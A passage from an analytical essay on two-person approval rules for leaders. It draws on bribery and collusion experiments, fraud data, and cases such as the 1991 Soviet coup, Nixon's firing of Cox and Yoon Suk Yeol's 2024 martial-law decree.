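Punishing the attempt also helps, in principle. If the leader with a 10% chance faced a penalty worth 50 in addition to losing office, a refusal probability of 25% would deter him, the same as for the secure leader. But the penalty must be something he would otherwise avoid, so the threat of a court sentence would do little to deter a leader who already expects to die in prison.

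### What the model leaves out

In the model, the initiator knows r and cannot change it, but a real initiator may choose the second signatory, pressure her or bypass her. His threatened position may also change her behaviour, because a minister who expects the president to be gone in a month has less to fear from refusing him.

Leaders also misjudge how likely they are to be refused. If the more secure leader thinks the second signatory is 20% likely to refuse when the chance is really 50%, he will try, and she will stop him half the time. Overconfidence therefore weakens deterrence in the same way desperation does.

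The model allows the initiator one attempt, with no chance to wait, ask for something smaller or try again later. It also covers only harmful acts. A threatened leader may propose something the country needs, and a signatory who refused everything from such a leader would block that too.

The most important assumption is that a reckless act would improve the leader's chance of survival. If it would make him more likely to fall, s₁ is lower than s₀ and he has no selfish reason to attempt it, however desperate he is. Research on leaders and war gives some evidence on whether this assumption is realistic.

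### Leaders' fates and diversionary war

The theory of diversionary war holds that leaders in trouble at home start conflicts abroad to rally support. The findings are mixed. Charles Ostrom and Brian Job (1986) studied American presidents' uses of force from 1949 to 1976 and found that domestic politics helped explain them. Joanne Gowa (1998) studied American military disputes from 1870 to 1992 and found no effect from the electoral calendar or from which party held power. Brett Ashley Leeds and David Davis (1997) found no consistent link between leaders' political vulnerability and disputes in 18 industrial democracies from 1952 to 1988.

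Insecurity may lead to conflict, and conflict may make a leader insecure, so Chiozza and Goemans estimated the two effects together in *Peace Through Insecurity* (2003). They found that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis, and that crises made leaders more likely to lose office. Diversionary theory predicts nearly the opposite. In the model's terms, s₁ would often be lower than s₀, and a threatened leader would do better not to act.

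Their next article, *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders* (2004), compares the effects of many domestic and international factors on how long leaders survive in office. It concludes that a leader can gain from a war even when the country loses from it, depending on the country's political institutions. The usual assumption in theories of war, that both sides would have done better to anticipate the result and settle, therefore need not hold for their leaders.

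What happens to leaders after they leave office may explain part of the disagreement. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) points out that most research assumes leaders simply want to stay in office, but how they lose it also matters. A leader may fall ill, leave through the regular procedure, or lose power irregularly, for example in a coup, and his later fate depends heavily on which. Leaders who lose an election can usually go home, while those overthrown by rivals often face exile, prison or death. Two leaders with the same 10% chance of staying in office can therefore have very different stakes.

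Chiozza and Goemans developed this distinction in their book *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), using more than 80 years of data on international conflict and the history of Central American leaders from 1848 to 1918. They argue that a leader who expects regular removal has little to gain and much to lose from a conflict, and that the reverse is true for a leader who expects forcible removal. If that is right, a study that combines both kinds of insecurity in one measure may find no effect, or even a negative one, because their effects partly cancel out.

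Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans made a related argument in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010). In their model, a leader is more willing to make concessions for peace when the outcome of the dispute has less effect on whether he stays in office and when losing office has milder consequences. They report that the model successfully predicts which kinds of non-democratic regime get involved in wars. It would also help explain why democracies rarely fight each other, because a war's outcome has relatively little effect on how long democratic leaders stay in office, and they fare relatively well after leaving it.

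These findings support a narrower version of the premise. Being unpopular, or likely to lose an election, does not by itself seem to make leaders start conflicts. Fear of what would follow a violent or irregular removal is a more plausible reason for them to risk a conflict. But leaders who fear a coup tend to govern countries where few institutions can stop them, so they may get into more conflicts because they are refused less often, not because they are keener to fight.

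Another limitation is that the data only record conflicts that happened, so they miss those that a leader wanted but his generals or ministers talked him out of. If officials resist a failing leader more than a secure one, threatened leaders could attempt more conflicts and still start fewer. Gambling for resurrection is also easiest to understand when a leader is continuing a war that is already going badly, rather than starting a crisis.

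The work on leaders' fates suggests that guaranteeing a leader's safety after office could reduce the temptation without relying on the second signatory. Suppose the leader with a 10% chance of survival would still have safety worth 40 if he left office quietly, but would forfeit it by attempting the act. Doing nothing is now worth 46 to him and a completed act is still worth 30, so he would not try even if he were certain of her signature. But such a guarantee may encourage wrongdoing earlier in a leader's term, and may let people escape justice for crimes they have already committed.

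### The argument about a "nuclear escape"

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Three months later, psychologist Paul Slovic and political scientist Rose McDermott argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) that the war had increased the risk of nuclear use. Slovic studies how people judge risk, and McDermott studies leaders' decisions. They contend that Donald Trump shows many of the psychological characteristics that may trigger an unwise and indefensible use of nuclear weapons, and that military and civilian leaders should be alert to this.

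Their earlier research gives some idea of the psychology involved. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, discusses four biases in leaders' decisions:

- overconfidence;
- the planning fallacy, which is a tendency to underestimate how long a plan will take and what it will cost;
- the illusion of validity, or too much faith in one's own reading of the evidence;
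- the prominence effect, in which one especially important goal, such as national security, crowds out the others.

That article is mainly about leaders of new nuclear powers, many of whom run personalist regimes and face little constraint from institutions or public opinion. An American president faces many more constraints in general, but hardly any on the launch order itself.

The experimental evidence comes from the public. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) report online survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. Participants considered versions of a scenario by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in which the United States can use a nuclear weapon against Iran to end a war that would otherwise cost many American lives, a choice resembling Truman's in 1945. Several psychological mechanisms increased support for a strike, including the affect heuristic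 (judging risks and benefits by how one feels about them) and psychic numbing (concern failing to grow with the number of victims). Support also depended on how participants compared the options.

Both lines of research can be put into the model, with some caution. Psychic numbing would reduce the weight a leader gives to harm. If that weight fell from 10 to 2, the refusal probability needed to deter the leader with a 10% chance of survival would rise from 67% to 74%. Overconfidence would have a larger effect. If the weight stayed at 10 but he thought the act would give him a 70% chance of survival instead of 40%, the required probability would be 83%. But the participants in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* answered questions about an imaginary war and had no office to lose, so the experiments do not test whether a threatened leader would gamble.

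Other writers have argued this from Trump's political situation. An opinion piece on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cites a Reuters report from late March in which officials said there was no clear exit strategy and that any withdrawal must not look like a defeat. By September, The Nation's *The Peril of Trump's Final Act* was describing a president trapped in a lost war, with the House repeatedly voting to end it and the midterm elections likely to bring investigations. It argued that he needed a way to declare victory, and that conventional bombs might not reach the facilities thought to lie under Iran's Pickaxe Mountain. Critics of the war wrote both pieces, and Trump rejects their description of it.

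One objection is that Trump's threats were a bargaining tactic. On 7 April he wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". A two-week ceasefire was announced 90 minutes before his deadline, according to *Nuclear brinkmanship usually works*, published on the statistician Nate Silver's website. Squassoni (2026), in *Nuclear costs of the Iran War*, calls the threats empty and possibly a ruse to create a dramatic background for the ceasefire. Grammar of War's *Was Iran About to Get Nuked?* concludes that a nuclear attack was not really imminent but still finds reason to worry.

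Later that month Trump said he would not use a nuclear weapon on Iran and that nobody should ever be allowed to use one (Silverio, 2026, *Trump Takes Dropping Nukes on Iran Off the Table*). His statement is evidence against the argument, but it does not bind him. He also said he did not need a nuclear weapon because conventional forces had already "decimated" Iran, and that reason would be weaker if he came to believe those forces had failed.

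Another objection is that a nuclear strike would not rescue Trump. Squassoni argues that using nuclear weapons in combat would serve no strategic or tactical purpose. If Trump agrees, he has nothing to gain from a strike. But the danger that Slovic and McDermott describe depends on what he believes, and an overconfident leader might wrongly expect a strike to end the war.

The Constitution bars Trump from another term, and removing him early would take a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so he is unlikely to lose the presidency before January 2029 even if he loses the war. If he cares most about office, he has a lot to lose and should be relatively easy to deter, which is a further difficulty for the model. The argument is stronger if he most fears a humiliating defeat, or the investigations that could follow it, because he may think he has little chance of avoiding those by doing nothing.

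Judging a leader's psychology from a distance is also unreliable. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump 'Doesn't Have the Capacity' To Grasp Ramifications of Nuclear War* (2026) reported similar warnings from Bandy Lee, a psychiatrist, who said that dangerous people become most dangerous before their downfall. It noted that this was an opinion and that she had presented no direct evidence of Trump's intentions. Shortly before the midterm elections of 3 November, it found no independently verified evidence that he had authorised a nuclear attack. Eight months of war without a nuclear strike are some evidence that he wasn't eager to order one, but they don't show whether he was never tempted or whether he expected his officers to refuse.

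## When the second signatory shares the stake

Only an actual refusal will stop a leader who has little left to lose. But the second signatory to a president or chief executive is often a minister or deputy, who may lose her own position if he loses his. She may therefore be least likely to refuse when the rule most depends on her refusal.

### Collusion between a supervisor and a worker

Economists study this problem as collusion. Tirole's 1985 working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, published in revised form in 1986, describes an organisation with three levels. A principal, such as a factory owner, wants good work from an agent, such as a worker. A supervisor, such as a production engineer, checks the work and reports to the principal.

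Suppose the worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner has to pay on delivery, before she can tell which parts are good. The engineer tests a sample and tells her how many were faulty.

If the owner can see every payment between the worker and the engineer, she can easily solve her problem by paying the engineer a fixed salary, so that he gains nothing by lying, and paying the worker less when the sample contains more faulty parts. But if the worker can reward the engineer secretly, this arrangement fails. Each faulty part that the engineer leaves out of his report saves the worker money and costs the engineer nothing, so they both do better if he reports a clean sample and they share the gain. The owner then learns nothing from his reports and gains nothing by employing him.

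This example is extreme because the owner has no other information. If she later gets an independent sign of quality, such as customers' complaints, she can make the engineer's pay depend on it. In the 1986 version of the model, the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it, and the principal prevents collusion by paying him for evidence that the agent would rather suppress. The payment has to be at least as attractive to him as what the agent would offer for his silence.

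The principal must therefore pay the engineer more to stay honest as the worker's stake rises. In a two-person rule, the initiator is in the worker's position, the second signatory is in the engineer's, and the principal is whoever the rule should protect, such as shareholders or the public. A factory can outbid a worker who might lose a week's bonus, but it is hard to imagine a state paying a minister enough to outbid a president trying to stay out of prison.

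Tirole expected most hidden rewards to be something other than money. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who had studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen usually sided with their workers and told managers little. Long relationships make such arrangements easier to enforce. Tirole thought this helped explain why organisations hire outside consultants and why some civil servants move from post to post.

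An agent can also pay the supervisor in advance not to monitor, so that there is never any evidence to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added this possibility to the model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. They found that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if monitoring is likely to produce information with little effort. That condition may not hold for a second signatory who would need weeks to investigate a file. If she signs without reading it, she helps the initiator and can later say she did not know.

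### The price of a signature

A side deal is an open or tacit exchange in which the second signatory approves an act in return for a benefit or protection. Suppose the act is wrongful and she knows it. Suppose also that the initiator will fall if she refuses and survive if she approves. She will approve if

B + L > πF + m

B is the benefit he can offer her, and L is what she would lose if he were removed from his position. Against these, π is the chance of exposure, F is the penalty she would then face, and m is her moral reluctance to take part.

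Suppose the second signatory faces a penalty of 50, a 30% chance of exposure and a moral cost of 10. The expected penalty is 15, and adding the moral cost gives 25. The initiator must therefore offer more than 25 to an outsider, who loses nothing if the initiator loses his position. A deputy who would lose 30 in that case needs no offer, because 30 is more than 25.

| Second signatory | Loss if the initiator falls | Expected penalty plus moral cost | Offer needed |
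|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 0 | 25 | More than 25 |
| Colleague with less to lose | 15 | 25 | More than 10 |
| Deputy | 30 | 25 | None |
| Deputy, if the chance of exposure is 50% | 30 | 35 | More than 5 |

The deputy's approval is harder to detect than a bribe because there are no payments or promises for an investigator to find, and the two signatories may never have discussed the matter. Laws against bribery can reduce B but not L. This deputy would refuse only if the chance of exposure were above 40% or the penalty were above about 67.

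An outsider can become like the deputy after one wrongful signature. Suppose she accepts 26 to sign, and her chance of being punished for signing would rise by 60 percentage points if the initiator fell. With a penalty of 50, his fall would now increase her expected loss by 30, so he can get her next signature without offering her anything.

A single signature rarely determines whether a leader survives. Suppose the act would raise his chance of survival from 10% to 40%. The deputy should then count only 30% of what she would lose if he fell, so L is 30 only if she would lose 100. A deputy who thinks the act will fail has no more reason to sign than an outsider does. Uncertainty also reduces the value of promises. An outsider who will be rewarded only if the leader survives should value a promise of 60 at 24, which is just too little to persuade her to sign.

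The initiator's rivals can also offer the deputy benefits. If they offer her 10 for refusing, she will sign only if the initiator offers her more than 5. They could also promise to let her keep her post, which would reduce L. But she has to believe them, and she has good reason not to if she has already signed several wrongful acts.

### Bribery games with two officials

Most of the experimental evidence comes from versions of a bribery game by Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999). One player can pay another, who plays an official, in the hope of a favour that harms other people. Players built up bribery relationships by returning each other's favours, and the harm to others had no apparent effect on their behaviour. A small risk of losing all their earnings reduced corruption, even though players typically underestimated that risk. This suggests the penalty in the condition above matters.

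In a bribery experiment at the University of Munich, Schikora (2011, *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*) tested what happens when there are two officials. A briber could send up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then deliver a favour that gave the briber 16 units and cost the official 4 and outsiders 24. The outsiders were other participants in most sessions and the charity Doctors without Borders in the rest. The 192 participants kept the same partners for ten rounds.

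Where two officials decided together, either could block the deal by continuing to object. They voted separately, and if they disagreed, they learned of this and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. Continued disagreement counted as a refusal.

A single official completed the corrupt deal 25% of the time. Pairs of officials did so 47% of the time when each received the whole bribe and 42% when they had to split it. If each official in a pair had independently agreed 25% of the time, both would have agreed only about 6% of the time.

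Both officials initially voted for the deal in 24% of cases when each received the whole bribe and in 22% when they split it. If those votes had been final, two officials would have been about as corrupt as one, though they might then have voted differently. The other corrupt deals, which account for the increase, began with a disagreement. Disagreements ended in a corrupt deal 72.6% of the time when each official received the whole bribe and 52.7% of the time when they split it.

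The messages help explain why objectors gave in. Of 132 statements, 56% argued for a strategy that would earn the officials more over the ten rounds, such as returning favours to keep the bribes coming. Only about 12% mentioned the harm to others, mostly in discussions that still ended in a corrupt deal. The experiment had only 28 pairs of officials, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the veto clearly did not make corruption rarer.

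Larger groups produced a similar result. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared China and Germany, with groups of three playing both the briber and the official. Group members could communicate and had to agree on one decision. The 504 participants were all students at the universities of Kassel and Nankai (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015, *Converted data*). Groups offered more bribes than individuals did and were more likely to accept them, according to a summary in *Easier Together* (Verbel, 2024).

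Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, got a more favourable result. They put both people on the briber's side, so a bribe went ahead only if both chose to pay it. This made no difference in a one-round game, but it reduced bribes when the game continued. The two bribers could not communicate, which Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, suggested might explain why the results differed.

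Horten ran a game at the University of Passau in which a bribe succeeded only if two officials both accepted it. Half a minute of online chat helped the officials coordinate but hardly changed how often each accepted, which was 50% without chat and 52% with it. The share of bribes that both accepted was 25% without chat and 41% with it, and the correlation between their decisions was about zero without chat and a little under 0.6 with it.

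This evidence is weak because Horten's work was a student seminar paper and the 177 participants received snacks and drinks instead of money. The same people also decided in several rounds, so the 178 offered bribes are not all independent observations. Bribers made fewer offers when the officials could chat, but the total number of successful bribes still rose.

A third party can do the coordinating. Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that requiring two people significantly reduced corruption in their bribery game because it increased uncertainty. But the benefit disappeared when an intermediary knew the lowest bribe the official would accept. An aide who knows what a minister wants from the president may be able to play the same role in a government.

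These experiments suggest that a second official is more useful if the two cannot bargain and do not know each other's price. Banks can arrange this for routine payments by sending each one to a reviewer the initiator does not know. This is much harder to arrange for a president and a defence minister, who speak every week.

### Lying in pairs

In most of these games, the two officials gain or lose together, so the games don't show how much of the corruption comes from having a shared interest. Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi tested this more directly in 2015. One player rolled a die and reported the number to a partner, who then did the same. If they reported the same number, each earned that many euros, and otherwise they earned nothing. Nobody else saw the rolls, so either player could lie safely.

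In Weisel and Shalvi's experiment, pairs who gained equally from reporting matching die rolls did so about four times in five. Honest pairs would report a match about one time in six. The pairs also reported matches 48% more often than people who rolled and reported alone. Brazen lying became less common when the researchers changed the payments so that the partners no longer gained equally, and it made little difference whose payment they changed. This is some of the best evidence that a second signatory needs separate interests, but it also suggests that an organisation could get a similar benefit by changing the initiator's incentives instead.

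The timing of a reward may matter as well. Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2016), in *Bribery*, had two people compete for a prize and let both bribe the referee. The bribes distorted her judgement when she could keep only the winner's bribe, but not when she could keep both regardless of her decision. If a deputy can keep her job only by deciding in the leader's favour, the job is like the winner's bribe. A past favour from the leader is less dangerous, because she keeps it whether or not she signs.

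Acting together may also make corruption feel less wrong. Verbel compared two ways of reaching the same corrupt outcome. In one, a citizen offered a bribe and an official decided whether to accept it. In the other, an official could embezzle money alone. The gains for the official and another person, and the loss for a third, were the same in both. Participants were 9 percentage points more likely to choose corruption when it took two people. Verbel attributes this to shared responsibility.

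The official who accepts a bribe in this game has much the same role as a second signatory, because the other person has already proposed the act and it goes ahead only if she agrees. In a separate experiment, a large majority of participants rated corruption as very socially inappropriate. They knew it was wrong, so reminding second signatories of the ethical rules may not do much on its own.

A meta-analysis by Margarita Leib and colleagues (2021) covers joint dishonesty much more broadly, with 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants in 21 kinds of task. People lied more together when the financial incentives were larger and when no third party suffered. They also lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased as a task went on. This fits the idea that one wrongful signature makes the next easier to obtain, although participants in these experiments didn't have to fear prosecution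 for their earlier lies.

### What student games show about crises

The stakes in these games are tiny. In Schikora's experiment, a unit was worth five cents, so a corrupt favour cost outsiders €1.20. No participant faced prison or had to explain the decision to an angry public. A minister asked to approve a massacre would probably feel a moral reluctance that no laboratory can reproduce.

Leib and colleagues found that larger incentives increased joint dishonesty, which suggests that the problem could be worse in a crisis. But they also found that people were more honest when a third party would suffer, and more honest in field studies than in the laboratory. It is unclear which effect would be stronger when both the gain and the harm are enormous.

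Players in these bribery games also compete for gains, whereas a deputy is often trying to avoid a loss. None of the games tested what people do when one player's downfall would ruin the other. Repeated rounds give strangers time to build trust, while a president and his defence minister may have trusted each other for years but face the decision only once.

The results still show that requiring two people to agree can increase wrongdoing, even though either can refuse. Schikora's officials could veto freely but often chose not to after a short conversation. The experiments don't show how likely a particular minister is to refuse in a crisis.

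### Fraud by groups and by executives

Fraud investigations involve larger sums and real penalties. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, publishes a report every two years on fraud by employees, managers and owners. Its 2022 edition covered 2,110 cases from 133 countries. The median loss was $57,000 when one person committed the fraud, $145,000 when two did, and $219,000 when three or more did.

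Seniority made an even larger difference. The median loss was $337,000 when an owner or executive committed the fraud and $50,000 when an ordinary employee did. In the 2024 edition, the median for owners and executives was $500,000.

Colluders steal more probably in part because they can defeat two-person rules, since an employee who can only prepare or only approve payments needs an accomplice. But a large fraud may also take more people to carry out. Executives also control larger sums, and their subordinates may help them because they are afraid.

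The cases are not a random sample either. The association asks its members about frauds they have investigated, and each tends to report a large one. The sample omits frauds that nobody discovered and those that a second signatory prevented by refusing. Groups may be easier to catch because any member can confess, or harder because the members who should check the accounts are taking part in the fraud. The figures therefore show that collusion is common in the serious cases investigators see, but they don't measure how often a two-person rule fails.

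### The Soviet nuclear briefcases in August 1991

In 1991 the Soviet Union had three briefcases for communicating about a nuclear launch. President Mikhail Gorbachev had one, defence minister Dmitry Yazov had another, and General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the General Staff, had the third. On 18 August, conspirators confined Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and cut his communications. The next day, a committee of senior officials, including Yazov, announced that it had taken power.

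These well-documented facts are enough to show the weakness of the arrangement. Of the three holders, Gorbachev was a prisoner, Yazov was a plotter, and Moiseyev reported to Yazov. A rule requiring any two of them to agree would have given Yazov and Moiseyev enough votes without Gorbachev. Yazov did not need a bribe, because he was likely to face a treason charge if the coup failed.

The plotters may have had a personal stake before the coup began. A new treaty, due for signature on 20 August, would have transferred power from their ministries to the republics. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, later wrote that he and Gorbachev had discussed replacing several officials who then joined the coup. He believed that the KGB, whose chairman was one of the plotters, had recorded the conversation. But Yeltsin had reason to portray his opponents as men protecting their jobs.

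Many claims about the briefcases are less certain. The journalist David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009) how the officers with Gorbachev's briefcase lost their connection and took the briefcase back to Moscow the next day. Accounts differ on whether the General Staff could have sent a valid launch order without the president. Moiseyev's role in the coup is also unclear. He denied taking part, and Gorbachev made him acting defence minister when the coup collapsed but removed him within days.

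Some later accounts say that the commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force agreed among themselves to ignore any launch order from the plotters. If so, the protection came from officers outside the three-briefcase arrangement. But once the coup had failed, Soviet officers had good reason to say they had resisted it. There is no public evidence that the plotters tried or wanted to use nuclear weapons, so nobody had to decide whether to go along with a launch.

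Yazov's behaviour changed as the coup went on. On 21 August, after three young men had died in clashes with troops in Moscow, senior commanders urged him to withdraw the army from the city, and he did. He then flew to Crimea to see Gorbachev. By then the coup looked likely to fail, and standing by the other plotters could no longer save him.

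## Choosing, replacing or bypassing the second signatory

A second signatory who would lose nothing if the initiator lost his position may still fail to stop him. If he appointed her, he may have picked someone likely to agree. If she refuses and he can dismiss her, he can ask her successor. He can also go ahead without her signature if the act does not physically depend on it.

### Trying one candidate after another

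Suppose each candidate refuses with probability r, independently of the others, and the initiator can ask n of them in turn. All of them refuse with probability rⁿ, so the probability that one agrees is

1 − rⁿ

If each candidate refuses 80% of the time, the initiator gets a second signature 20% of the time with one candidate to ask, 49% with three and 67% with five. The table also shows results for candidates who are easier or harder to persuade.

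| Each candidate refuses | One candidate | Three candidates | Five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 88% | 97% |
| 80% of the time | 20% | 49% | 67% |
| 95% of the time | 5% | 14% | 23% |

Even if each potential second signatory refuses 95% of the time, an initiator who could ask 14 of them would be slightly more likely than not to find one who agreed.

Being able to replace a signatory who refuses also weakens deterrence. In the earlier model, a 67% chance of refusal was enough to deter a leader with a 10% chance of keeping office, so one candidate who refuses 80% of the time would deter him. Two such candidates would both refuse only 64% of the time, so he would try. The more secure leader, with a 60% chance of keeping office, would try only if he could ask at least seven such candidates.

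These figures assume that the initiator can replace people instantly and without consequences. In practice, he can ask only as many people as he can reach before the opportunity passes. A president who has ten minutes to respond to incoming missiles would hardly have time to replace one person who refused, while one who wants to end a criminal investigation may have months. Replacement can be very quick when succession rules let a deputy take over as soon as the post is empty.

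Dismissals also weaken a leader politically. Suppose a threatened leader has a 10% chance of keeping office if he never attempts the act and a 40% chance if the first candidate signs, and each dismissal lowers the second figure by 10 percentage points. After three dismissals, completing the act would leave him no better off than if he had never tried. Because the dismissals damage him whether or not he gets the signature, a leader who has already dismissed two people may carry on even though he would have done better not to start.

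The assumption that candidates refuse independently is also doubtful. Although correlated errors make a second reviewer less useful, she is harder to replace if other candidates would refuse the same acts. Suppose that 60% of the acts the initiator might propose are so plainly unlawful that everybody would refuse, and that each candidate independently refuses the rest half the time. Each still refuses 80% of the time overall, but asking three candidates now gives him only a 35% chance of a signature, and he can never get above 40% however many he asks.

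An initiator who knows the candidates can raise his chance of getting a second signature by choosing the person most likely to agree. If five people would refuse with probabilities of 95%, 90%, 80%, 75% and 60%, a random choice gives him a 20% chance of agreement, and choosing the most compliant person gives him 40%. He can make this choice long before he needs the signature, when the appointment looks routine and has no downside for him.

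### The Saturday Night Massacre

In October 1973 Richard Nixon had to ask three officials before one would sign the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate burglary and its cover-up. Elliot Richardson, the attorney general, had appointed Cox and promised the Senate not to dismiss him except for "extraordinary improprieties". Richardson had also put the promise into a Justice Department regulation, so Nixon needed the attorney general's cooperation to dismiss Cox.

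Nixon had a strong personal reason to want Cox gone. In July a former aide had revealed that Nixon secretly recorded his conversations, and Cox demanded the recordings of nine of them. On 12 October an appeals court ordered Nixon to hand them over. Nixon instead offered summaries, which a senator would check against the tapes, if Cox agreed to ask for no more. Cox rejected the offer in public on Saturday 20 October and was fired a few hours later.

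1. Nixon ordered Richardson to dismiss Cox. Richardson refused because of his promise to the Senate, and resigned.

2. William Ruckelshaus, the deputy attorney general, was next in line. He also refused. He offered his resignation, but the White House announced that Nixon had dismissed him.

3. Robert Bork, the solicitor general, then became acting attorney general. He had made no promise to the Senate and believed the order was lawful. He signed a letter dismissing Cox.

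Bork wrote in his memoir *Saving Justice* (2013) that he had meant to resign after signing, but Richardson and Ruckelshaus persuaded him to stay so the department would still have a leader. He also wrote that Nixon then promised him the next Supreme Court vacancy. On this account, the promise came after he signed, so it could not have induced him to sign.

Two refusals out of three are weak evidence about r, because the three men were in different positions. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had both given the Senate assurances about Cox's independence, and they would have lost their reputations by breaking their word. Nixon then reached the third man in the order of succession, who had no such obligation.

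After the dismissals, hundreds of thousands of telegrams reached Washington, most of them hostile to Nixon, and members of Congress introduced resolutions to impeach him. Three days after Cox's dismissal, Nixon agreed to hand over the tapes Cox had wanted. In November a federal judge ruled the dismissal illegal, but Cox did not return.

Nixon also had to accept a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, whom a revised regulation barred him from dismissing without the consensus of eight congressional leaders. In effect, a dismissal now needed signatures from people Nixon had not appointed and could not remove. Jaworski demanded more tapes, and the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to surrender them in July 1974. One of them showed that Nixon had joined the cover-up within a week of the burglary, and he resigned in August.

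So the need for the attorney general's signature did not prevent Cox's dismissal, but it made the dismissal so politically damaging that Nixon did not dismiss Cox's successor. The tapes might have brought Nixon down even if he had left Cox alone. Much of the damage also depended on the refusals being public. If Richardson and Ruckelshaus had left quietly for private reasons, Bork's signature would have attracted far less attention.

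### What South Korean law required

South Korea's president must involve more people to declare martial law than Nixon had to involve to dismiss a prosecutor. Article 77 of the constitution permits martial law in a war or similar national emergency, when military necessity or public order calls for troops. The Cabinet, formally the State Council, must deliberate first, and Lee points out in *Han Duck-soo and the responsibility of the Cabinet* that Article 89 requires this even in an emergency. Article 82 requires the prime minister and the ministers concerned to countersign the president's written acts. The president must then notify the National Assembly without delay, and must lift martial law if a majority of all its members demands it.

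In January 2026 Judge Baek Dae-hyun gave the first criminal verdict against Yoon Suk Yeol, who had declared martial law as president on 3 December 2024. Baek said the constitution requires deliberation to prevent abuse of presidential power and check "unilateral decision-making", according to The Korea Times' *Ex-president sentenced to 5 years in prison*.

The Cabinet is poorly placed to constrain the president, who chairs it, appoints and can dismiss its ministers, and does not have to follow its advice. A prime minister's countersignature is closer to a veto, but the army can carry out the president's orders without it.

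Three months before the decree, Yoon also moved his defence minister, Shin Won-sik, to another post and replaced him with Kim Yong-hyun, a former general who had run Yoon's security service. Shin later testified that he had objected when Yoon talked that spring of using emergency powers, though this does not prove that Yoon replaced him for that reason. As a result of the change, the minister responsible for the army on 3 December supported the plan.

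### The night of 3 December 2024

Yoon first intended to declare martial law at 10 p.m., according to special prosecutors who reconstructed the evening from security-camera footage and other evidence (Dong-Ilbo, *Special prosecutor indicts Yoon on perjury in trial*, 2025). In their timetable, he began at 8:30 p.m. to summon Prime Minister Han Duck-soo and a handful of other Cabinet members, too few for the quorum of 11. His staff started calling six more ministers at 9:14 p.m. The meeting lasted about five minutes, and Yoon announced martial law on television at 10:27 p.m.

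The Seoul High Court found that Yoon had violated the rights of nine Cabinet members by convening a select few to simulate a formal meeting, as Michigan Public reported in *South Korean court sentences ex-President Yoon to 7 years in prison* (2026). Seven of the nine received no notice of the meeting, and the other two were invited too late to attend. The trial court had cleared him of violating the rights of those two.

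AP's *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* reports that several attendees, including Han, testified that Yoon had simply informed them of his decision. The finance and foreign ministers told lawmakers that they had objected. Han said that everyone he could remember had been worried and had tried to dissuade Yoon, but Kim Yong-hyun testified that some ministers had agreed. They all gave these accounts after the decree had failed, when it was much better for a minister to have objected. None of them had countersigned the declaration before Yoon went on television.

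Any one of the ministers may have been able to break the quorum by walking out. Han's trial court found that only the minimum number needed had gathered, according to JURIST's *Former South Korea PM sentenced to 23 years*. Yoon would probably have gone ahead anyway, but without the appearance of a Cabinet meeting, and the commanders who received his orders would have had a clearer reason to doubt them.

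Prosecutors argued that Yoon had not planned a proper meeting and called the extra ministers only because Han suggested it. When Yoon denied this at Han's trial, they charged him with perjury. The High Court acquitted him. According to Han Young-hye's *Yoon cleared again in perjury appeal tied to Han insurrection trial*, the court concluded that a man with his position and career must have known that the Cabinet had to deliberate, and that he seemed to want to meet the minimum requirements. The Supreme Court made the acquittal final on 26 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026).

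On either account, the legal requirement for a Cabinet meeting delayed martial law by at most 27 minutes. The ministers who learned of the plan did not use that time to warn the public, and most lawmakers heard about it from the broadcast.

### A signature four days late

Yoon's office then tried to supply the missing paperwork by producing a proclamation dated 3 December with the signatures that the constitution required. The trial court found that the document was created on 7 December and called it a "fake proclamation". Yoon and his officials later discarded it. Prosecutors charged a presidential aide, Kang Ui-gu, with conspiring with Yoon and Han to make the document, according to KBS World's *Special Counsel Indicts Yoon For Perjury Over Testimony In Han Duck-soo Trial*.

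Martial law was already over when the countersignature was obtained four days later, so it could not have stopped anything. Its only use was to make the declaration look lawful. That same day, 7 December, the National Assembly held its first vote on impeaching Yoon, which failed because most of his party stayed away. By then Yoon and Han both had reason to fear an investigation, so Han shared Yoon's stake when he signed, even if he had not shared it on the night of the decree.

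The false document suggests that the people around Yoon took the countersignature seriously as a legal protection, but the lack of one had not delayed a single order to the troops. A signature that matters only in court has little effect on someone who expects to win and so avoid trial, though it can deter someone who expects to face a court.

### How the National Assembly ended the decree

That night, only people Yoon had not chosen stopped him. Soldiers and police surrounded the National Assembly, but enough lawmakers got inside, some by climbing the fence. Shortly after 1 a.m. on 4 December, all 190 members present voted to demand an end to martial law; the constitution required 151 votes out of 300. The Cabinet met again before dawn and lifted the decree about six hours after Yoon had announced it.

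As a second signatory, the assembly differed from the Cabinet in almost every important way. Voters elected its members, and Yoon had no legal power to dismiss them or decide which of them attended. Opposition parties held 192 seats and could have passed the resolution alone, but 18 members of Yoon's party also voted for it.

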